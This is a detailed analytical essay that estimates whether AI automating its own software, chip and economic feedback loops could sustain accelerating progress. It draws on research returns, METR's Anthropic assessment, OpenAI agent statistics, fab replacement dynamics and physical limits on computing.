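Researchers' impressions suggest a much smaller weight. The scenario *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of the compute, and Forethought reports that they expected to progress 40 percent more slowly. With σ at 1, that answer implies a weight for compute of about 0.22. Equal weights would imply a slowdown of 68 percent, and a weight of two thirds would imply 78 percent. But it is hard to see why companies would spend so much on chips if researchers could do without most of them. The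 researchers may be underestimating how much they rely on large experiments, or they may have been thinking only of the near future.

Forethought's note gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, at least 100,000-fold within a year. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that increase would take five years. Forethought expects compute to hold back the early stages only a little, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labor has grown enormously. The table supports this only in part, since the results for those two values already differ by a factor of three with a thousand times the labor.

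The note also describes r as "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if σ is 1. But Forethought's later simulation, which assumes a σ of 1, used a median r of 1.2, so the margin is narrow even without a ceiling.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A shortage of compute could slow progress even if thinking were a perfect substitute for experiments. A company also needs chips to train the models that use its new algorithms, and some algorithms, like the transformer, help much less in small models.

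*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms for the main training run improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Over five years, the gain is about 8-fold for small models and almost 100-fold for the largest. The usual estimates of software progress assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

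If progress on a fixed stock of chips resembled the small-scale rate, r would be less than half of what the frontier rate suggests. An estimate of 1.4 would drop to about 0.6. This is probably too pessimistic, because a company with today's largest clusters is not working at small scale, but r would clearly be lower than the frontier rate suggests.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give a toy model of the extreme case. The conventional assumption is that capability, C, equals the quality of algorithms, A, times training compute, T. Their alternative is

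C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

| A | T | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In the second row, automated researchers have doubled the quality of algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. The conventional model predicts twice the capability, while the alternative predicts that capability stays at T² until the company gets more training compute. Both models predict the same results in the first and third rows, which resemble the actual history of AI, when algorithms and compute improved together. It would therefore be hard to tell from that history alone which model is right, even though they disagree about whether better algorithms would still increase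 capability if the supply of new chips stopped.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer an objection to their own model. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. With compute growing every year, a method that would help next year's larger models was more useful than one that slightly improved small ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not test or use algorithms that need more compute than it has, so it would look instead for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

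This is plausible, and if true, the software loop would avoid the extreme case. But it does not show that small-scale methods can improve as fast as large-scale ones have. The small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year comes from a period when the best-funded researchers were mostly not working on small-scale methods. It may therefore understate how fast those methods could improve, but nobody knows by how much.

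### Experiments on experiments

Historical records may never be enough to distinguish these possibilities, because labor, compute and training runs all grew together. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, testing how algorithmic gains change with scale, and measuring the contributions of better data and better algorithms separately.

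Cunningham and colleagues describe a trial to estimate σ directly. An AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest two cheaper alternatives. The company could vary AI labor instead of human labor, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

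The survey would help estimate the weights, but it could hardly measure σ. With equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort by 38 percent if ρ is −0.4, by 40 percent if it is −0.2 and by 41 percent if it is 0, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. The predictions differ clearly only when labor increases far more than compute. With a hundred times the labor and the same compute, research effort would be 3.9, 6 or 10 times as high, respectively. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI researchers for a small team. Even so, a trial lasting a few weeks would probably underestimate σ, because the team would still be organizing its work around scarce labor.

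## How strong is the software loop inside AI companies now?

Cunningham and colleagues also have a shortcut that avoids separating labor from compute. They look at how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable, whatever mix of thinking and experiments produces the gain. With that number and two others, they can estimate whether the software loop already sustains itself. In September 2026, they tentatively concluded that it doesn't yet but is getting stronger.

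### The 15 percent threshold

The software loop sustains itself on fixed inputs if the elasticities of its three links multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, which makes the third term 6.5. They set the first term, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.

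The middle term must then exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual response by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

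At 9 percent per point, the product of the three terms is 0.56. This works like an r below 1 in the simple model, so the loop multiplies outside growth by about 2.3 but can't replace it.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The return of 1 combines a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress with growth in staff and experimental compute. It leaves out the compute used to run AI agents for research, because no company publishes that figure. This omission has begun to matter, because OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort is therefore probably growing faster than threefold a year. Algorithmic progress may also have sped up, so combining the new figure for effort with the old one for progress would be a mistake.

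Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Two of them, which cover the whole process of building a model, including improvements after the main training run, are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, because it applies only to human tasks, and research also needs compute. If labor makes up a third of research effort, roughly its share of the cost of training models, fourfold labor raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6.

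| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 1 | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 1.1 | 13% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 9% |
| Uplift applies only to labor, a third of effort | 1 | 15% | 3% |
| Both of the last two | 2.1 | 7% | 3% |

Only the third row passes the threshold, and its inputs are not very consistent with each other. With a slope of 6.5, a tenfold yearly gain in algorithms would by itself add 15 points a year. Claude models took more than a year to gain 16 points, and some of that presumably came from more training compute.

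The middle term can also be estimated without surveys. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research labor as the compute that runs it, multiplied by capability raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.3. The response of research effort to capability is then this power times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. With a power of 0.3, that share would have to be about half for the loop to reach the threshold. With a power of 0.15, all research spending would have to go to running AI. The estimate behind these powers dates from 2023 and is probably out of date, but it suggests that it is useful to track how much a company spends on AI researchers relative to everything else, since a higher ratio likely means a stronger loop.

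### Why the response is probably rising

The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have added much more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by humans and Claude, in which the 2025 models made the better choice half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

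*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic staff were informally citing an uplift of about 12-fold from internal models. If uplift rose from 4-fold to 12-fold within about seven ECI points, the most recent gains would be above the threshold, at least on the generous assumption that labor makes up all research effort.

All of this relies heavily on researchers' judgments of their own productivity, which are poor evidence. A May 2026 survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also argued, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Randomized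 trials would be better, but METR has found its own trial method increasingly unreliable with newer models. The upward trend across surveys is more believable than any individual number.

### Fast progress on work that is easy to check

ECI can rise without AI improving equally at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Narrow capability consists largely of optimization work that a computer can check, such as making a training program run faster. The software loop needs only narrow capability, so AI that is good at optimizing training code can help build a successor that is even better at it, while both remain mediocre at jobs where success is hard to measure. This could happen if existing methods are enough to surpass people at optimizing algorithms while other jobs require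 data that AI companies don't have.

Coding and mathematics would probably speed up as well, since their results are also easy to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

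The software loop may also stop producing gains sooner if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it by 49.5 percent. Overall efficiency cannot double until AI also improves the other step.

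METR published some evidence of such limits in July 2026. In its experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labor for each one percent of improvement. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, they made almost no further progress. Narrow progress could still spread to other tasks. For example, an AI searching for better benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any task.

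### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got a closer look at one company than any outside group had before. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks and a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR received no payment from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail.

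METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Progress on it since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

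METR compared average rates in two periods. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising, but one year of noisy scores can hardly show whether it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the scores for publicly released models could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but thinks adding the unreleased models rules this out.

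METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more when it began in late 2025. Progress has sped up before without automated research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies started building reasoning models and using more reinforcement learning. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) warned in the spring that a jump in capability could reflect a one-time increase in training compute. But METR saw Anthropic's training data and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

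Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers catch up. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which Cunningham and colleagues would need to redo their calibration.

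Anthropic's public statements have also been more cautious than its private figures. In August, it wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

AI was not running Anthropic's research, even at twice the old pace. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

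### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about what they achieve with it. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts the hours that agents run. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. By mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

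An agent-day is not equivalent to a day of human research. In the same report, agents did very little high-level planning, and humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November, a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave figures for October. Agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If those tasks were typical of all research work and took people no time to delegate or check, agents would do 46 percent of the work and researchers would be about 1.9 times as fast. Researchers presumably choose tasks that agents are likely to complete, so the real gain from these tasks alone would be smaller.

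Success also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models. This weakness matters for the software loop because more efficient serving code lets the same chips run more AI researchers. By then the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, four times the August figure.

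### Would the pace hold on fixed chips?

The software loop has to work without additional hardware, but compute grew throughout the period these reports cover. For example, experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. The 100-fold rise in the share of compute for coding agents likewise gives AI researchers more chips rather than better software. That rise also can't continue for long, because the share must have started at 1 percent or less and can't exceed 100 percent.

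METR's result has a similar gap. Training compute goes into the models themselves, while research compute also pays for experiments and for running AI agents. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out faster growth in research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them proportionally more compute. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

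(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying labor's 55 percent by METR's 80 percent gives AI's share of the acceleration, 44 percent.

Cotra interprets the same doubling very differently. Overall progress comes from both software and training compute, so doubling its pace through software alone requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally and research compute stays on its old path, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for a wider range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the 12-fold uplift that staff reported.

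Both accounts fit METR's headline number, but they differ on what would happen with less compute. Suppose software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and software now improves three times as fast. In Tadepalli's account, research labor and research compute have both grown to about three times what they would otherwise have been. Without the extra research compute, software would improve only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast as before. If training compute had also stopped growing, overall progress would be about 0.9 times the old pace, so the acceleration would disappear. In Cotra's account, software would at first still improve three times as fast without the extra research compute, and overall progress would be 1.5 times the old pace even if training compute had stopped growing.

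Tadepalli's assumption that research compute grew in step with labor is plausible, but he can't confirm it from public data. Extra chips for research are expensive or have to be diverted from training and serving customers, so Anthropic may have added less compute than his model implies. AI would then account for more of the doubling. The main outside support for Cotra's estimate is self-reported uplift, the least reliable evidence available. Tadepalli's objection seems strong enough that the doubling should not count as evidence for a loop that runs on fixed hardware.

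A monthly record of how much research compute goes to experiments and how much to running AI agents would help decide between them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish their compute allocation, the share of research that AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment. Even if completed, the check would not have shown the split between experiments and agents.

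After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in August it restricted work on one of them, Astra. Within a week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips and made up about 85 percent of the drop. They clearly had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. OpenAI didn't publish how the interruptions affected the rate of algorithmic progress, which would have been more informative.

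A direct test would hold the chips fixed and change only the AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial of how much extra capability adds to research productivity. To test the software loop, each team would need the same total compute for its agents and experiments, with only some teams getting a newer model. If the newer model scored ten ECI points higher, teams using it would do about 2.4 times as much research at a response of 9 percent per point, and about 4.7 times as much at the 15 percent threshold.

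## Is automating chip research enough if people still run the fabs?

A fixed number of chips can provide a growing amount of compute, because companies can replace chips that wear out with better ones. If AI took over the research at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML while people kept building and running the plants, the same fabs could add more compute every year.

### Better chips from the same fabs

Suppose the company with 10,000 chips replaces 20 percent of them, or 2,000, each year. Researchers then design a chip that is twice as fast and no harder to make. Once all the old chips are gone, the company has as much compute as 20,000 of the old ones, although the fabs never made more than 2,000 chips a year.

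Let H be chip quality, the number of calculations a new chip performs per second. If fabs make a constant number of chips and each new chip replaces a worn-out one, the stock of compute, K, ends up proportional to H. If software doesn't change, research labor is also proportional to H. If that labor does all the chip research, the software loop's equation applies with H in place of S, so progress accelerates if the return to hardware research, r, is above 1. This requires working fabs, but not automated or additional ones.

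If fabs make a constant number of chips each year and 20 percent of the chips in use are retired annually, a chip stays in service for five years on average, so a new design takes about five years to spread through the stock. It spreads much faster if output is growing.

| Years after a new design arrives | Share of new chips, constant output | Share of new chips, output doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
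| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 49% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | 99% |

Scrapping old chips early doesn't help, because the fabs still make the same number of new ones. But the lag is shorter when designs keep improving, because the newest chips supply most of the compute. If each year's chips are 40 percent better than the last, the total stock is only two to three years behind the newest designs.

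The lag delays acceleration but doesn't change the threshold. Suppose r is 3, there is no crowding, and chip quality would take two years to double for the first time if companies could upgrade every chip instantly.

| Compute relative to the start | Years with instant upgrades | Years with 20 percent annual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 times | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 8 times | 4.1 | 9.3 |

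Each doubling still takes less time than the previous one, but the first takes more than five years. AI companies could shorten the wait by using the newest chips for research and passing older ones on to other users. If research needed only a fifth of all chips, one year's output would be enough to replace every chip it uses.

### How high is the return to chip research?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This implies a high r, though the statistic is usually considered discouraging. Under Moore's law, density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times in four decades. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, so r is about 5. Each doubling of density required only about 15 percent more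 researchers than the one before. If each doubling of chip quality also doubled the AI research staff, the staff would grow much faster than required.

The same shortcut gave an r of 2.4 for the Stockfish chess program, while the full analysis gave 0.83. Moore's law was much steadier than progress in chess, so the shortcut is probably more reliable here. Even an error of the same size would leave r at about 1.7.

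Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5 and then adjust it for a world in which AI does the research.

| Reason for adjusting | Change | r afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: all inputs to hardware research | | 5 |
| AI supplies only the thinking, assumed to be 60 percent of inputs | × 0.6 | 3 |
| More compute also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 6 |
| Easy improvements run out | × 2/3 | 4 |

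They lower their estimate of r once more, without giving a number, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

The factor of 2 for capability matters less here than it did for software, because removing it leaves r at 2 for hardware but only 0.6 for software. The hardware estimate falls below 1 only if several assumptions are wrong together, for example if the factor of 2 is unjustified and the shortcut is as far off as it was for chess. Still, Davidson and colleagues give the chip-technology loop only about a 65 percent chance of sustaining acceleration on its own. That is low for a central estimate of 4, and it suggests they have serious doubts about whether the historical record applies.

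If the same AI workforce improves both chips and software, the two returns add up, so hardware alone may not need an r above 1. With an r of 0.7 for software, hardware needs only a little more than 0.3. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 75 percent chance that the two loops together sustain acceleration.

### What AI does in chip research today

Chip companies have used AI in design for several years. Google's AlphaChip, for example, arranges blocks of circuitry on a chip. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that Google's Jeff Dean cites it as a success in placement and routing, which means deciding where circuits go and how to wire them together.

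Nvidia's NVCell is a better documented case. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it must redraw a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits that make up a chip. This used to take eight engineers about ten months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, a single GPU now does it overnight. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains that NVCell learned by trial and error. A separate program flags violations of the design rules, and NVCell receives a reward for fixing each one and a small penalty for every step it takes. Its cells match or beat human designs on size, power and speed.

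Eighty engineer-months is a small saving for a company with thousands of engineers. The ten-month wait may matter more if the rest of the design could not proceed without the library.

Another Nvidia system, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, describes its designs as "bizarre" and 20 to 30 percent better than human ones. He also says the company is still "a long way" from having AI design a chip without human input, Tom's Hardware reports.

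AI agents are now part of the commercial software that most chip designers use. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell agents for chip design. The companies mean different things by "autonomous", and all the agents still depend on older design tools. Synopsys plans to make a set of seven specialized agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

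Better chips also speed up the design of their successors. In July, Nvidia said that two verification programs, which check a chip design for errors before a fab makes it, ran 1.5 times as fast on its new Vera processors. Nvidia is using the processors with AI agents to develop its next graphics chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026). This is a small working example of the chip-technology loop, though people still do much of the research.

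All of these systems arrange or check transistors that fabs can already make. An advance in the manufacturing process makes the transistors smaller or more efficient. PrefixRL achieved a gain of 20 to 30 percent only for certain circuits, and at the pace of Moore's law, a gain of that size takes six to nine months. Designers have other ways to improve chips, such as calculating with shorter numbers, but they can't keep halving their length for long.

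Process control means adjusting a fab's machines during production so that fewer chips come out defective. AI could use it to get more working chips from the same plant, but the gain is limited. If 80 percent of chips already work, perfect control would produce only 25 percent more working chips.

The r of 5 comes from transistor density, which depends mainly on the manufacturing process. But the best evidence that AI can do chip research comes from chip design, where it has succeeded with layouts. That success is weak evidence that AI could sustain the rate of progress that produced the high return.

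### Why process research is harder to speed up

A program can check a chip layout in seconds, but a fab has to test a new way of making transistors on real silicon wafers to find out whether it works. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate hardware research later than software research. Hardware research is also more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from experts to apprentices who don't work at AI companies, so there is less data to train AI on.

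The need for physical trials is another reason to doubt the adjustment from 5 to 3. Multiplying by 0.6 is correct if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment is 1, so that more thinking can always make up for fewer trials. If it is 0.71, the value Epoch AI borrowed from American manufacturing, and equipment has a weight of 40 percent, then unlimited AI labor can raise research effort only about tenfold. Better software might let AI companies run more experiments on the same chips, but it wouldn't add hours on a fab's research line. Accurate simulations could replace some of the trials, and faster chips would speed up those simulations. The number of trials they could replace is probably the most important unknown in this part of the argument.

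Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that research often consists of steps that have to be done in order. He imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the project, they will not double productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but at any given time a project can use only a limited number of researchers.

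The historical r can't reveal this limit if past research never reached it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint. The number of chip researchers took about four decades to grow 18-fold, and AI could bring a larger increase within months. An r above 1 still means acceleration if tools for dividing up the work improve as fast as the AI workforce grows. If they improve more slowly, acceleration is slower or doesn't happen. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for its timing incomplete.

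Past gains credited entirely to research also depended partly on more expensive plants. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital as well as labor. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a fab doubles about every four years, or once for every two doublings of density. If AI research made density double every six months and this relationship held, a state-of-the-art fab would cost four times as much after two years. People would have to build and install the equipment for these new plants even if the number of chips stayed constant, as the replacement argument assumes.

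Davidson and colleagues measure chip progress in calculations per dollar. If a fab cuts its costs but makes the same chips in the same numbers, that measure improves, but the fab produces no more compute than before. If electricity is limited too, a chip that is twice as fast but uses twice the power doesn't help either. With fixed fabs and power, H has to rise both per chip and per unit of energy, and r for that kind of progress could be lower than 5.

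### From a new design to installed chips

How long an improvement takes to reach data centers depends on which part of the industry it comes from. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fabs can start making a new design within weeks if it uses an existing process. Bringing a new process into a fab takes months. When ASML improves its lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, the new machines must first be built and installed. Discoveries in basic materials science can take much longer.

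Davidson and colleagues also estimate that it takes about 12 months to make as many new chips as already exist. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about every 12 months. Rising output contributed to that growth, so the estimate depends on an expansion of production that the chip-technology loop is supposed not to need. If output were constant and 20 percent of chips were retired each year, making as many new chips as already exist would take five years. Fabs could make more AI chips for a while by making fewer chips for phones and laptops, but eventually they would run out of capacity to convert.

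Faster chips can speed up chip research, an idea that goes back to a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In his model, AI does the work behind Moore's law, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI's research. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

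*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this result depends on the time for one trip around the loop shrinking toward zero. If a trip always takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and growth cannot reach infinity in finite time. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each trip brings a larger improvement than the last. For chips, a trip includes design, testing, manufacturing and installation. If this always takes at least a year, at most five successive generations fit into five years, however fast the AI researchers work.

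Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten the delays, starting with design, where the delays are already shortest. A company could also run several projects at once, so that a new design arrives every few months. But later projects would have to begin before the chips from earlier ones were available to help.

### How much better can chips get?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that today's type of chip could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Landauer's principle sets a more distant limit, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. If a simple calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, roughly three million times as many as the 10^13 or so that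 today's chips perform. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go even further.

These limits affect how long r stays above 1. If r starts at 4 and falls steadily with each doubling to zero at the limit, as in Forethought's software simulation, it drops below 1 after three quarters of the doublings. That happens after about a 50-fold improvement with a 200-fold limit, and after about a 75,000-fold improvement with Landauer's limit.

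A 50-fold gain would be large, but a chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year would provide the same increase in compute in a little over four years. A gain far beyond 50-fold would probably require a different kind of chip, made from new materials with new machines, and people would have to refit or rebuild the fabs before the loop could continue.

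## How fast can compute grow while people still build the fabs and power plants?

An AI company can also get more compute through the economic loop, by spending its revenue on chips that run and train more AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. Such a chip could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so companies would order chips as fast as suppliers could make them.

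As long as people build the plants, the loop's speed depends on construction, skilled labor, equipment and finance. The loop stops when one more chip earns less than it costs.

### When does revenue buy enough compute?

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for the software loop to include this money. Write ε(X,Z) for the percentage change in X when Z rises by one percent. Growth then accelerates by itself if

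ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / (1−ε(Ȧ,A))
+ ε(Y,C) · [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
+ ε(C,A) · ε(Y,C) · [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / (1−ε(Ȧ,A)) > 1

A is the quality of algorithms, Ȧ the speed at which they improve, C capability and Y output. T is training compute, D data, E compute for experiments and K compute that runs AI researchers. The first line is the software loop. In the second, more capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data, and these make AI more capable without any change in algorithms. In the third, the extra output pays for research compute, which leads to better algorithms. If AI had no effect on output, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the software loop would remain.

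Y can be GDP or a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the economic terms, but their other figures show roughly what the condition requires. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of research effort, the return to research is 1, and data can be ignored. Let y be the percentage by which output rises when training compute rises by one percent. The second line is then y and the third is two thirds of y. With the software loop at 0.56, the condition becomes 0.56 + 1.67y > 1, so y must exceed 0.26. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) then has to raise output by about 4 percent. If AI's help applies only to research labor, the software loop is weaker and the requirement rises to about 7 percent.

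A single company can probably meet it. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Even if we assume the whole 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 came in those few months, revenue grew about 10 percent per point. Some of that growth presumably came from customers catching up with older models, so capability gains may raise revenue by less than this.

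If each point had raised GDP by 4 percent, GDP would have nearly doubled over the same 16 points, but it grew far less. The economic loop is therefore strong for a leading AI company and very weak for the economy around it. The condition also assumes that twice the output buys twice as much new compute. That is reasonable for one buyer in a large market, but if all buyers double their orders at once, suppliers have to build more factories.

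### How fast compute is growing now

If r is below 1, the growth of the chip supply determines how fast research labor can grow in the long run. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of that supply.

| | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of new AI chips | grows 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) | about sixfold (2023) |
| Total AI computing capacity | grew 2.6-fold in a year | 3.3-fold a year (since 2022) |
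| Capacity to run AI agents | grew 4.6-fold in a year | none; total compute served as a stand-in |
| Power of the largest AI data center | 1,037 megawatts (November 2026) | 946 megawatts (September 2026) |

The first row comes from an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Sales surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have since doubled about every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The older figure in the second row, also from Epoch AI, includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

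The third row, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is more encouraging for the supply of AI researchers. How well a chip runs agents depends heavily on things other than its calculations per second, such as how much memory it has. Because newer chips have improved in these other ways, a given amount of compute can support more AI research labor than it did a year ago, even with the same software. But this gain still depends on fabs to make the new chips.

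Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis. The power capacities it compares cover only computing hardware. Adding Epoch's default allowances for cooling and other overhead brings each site to at least 1,200 megawatts.

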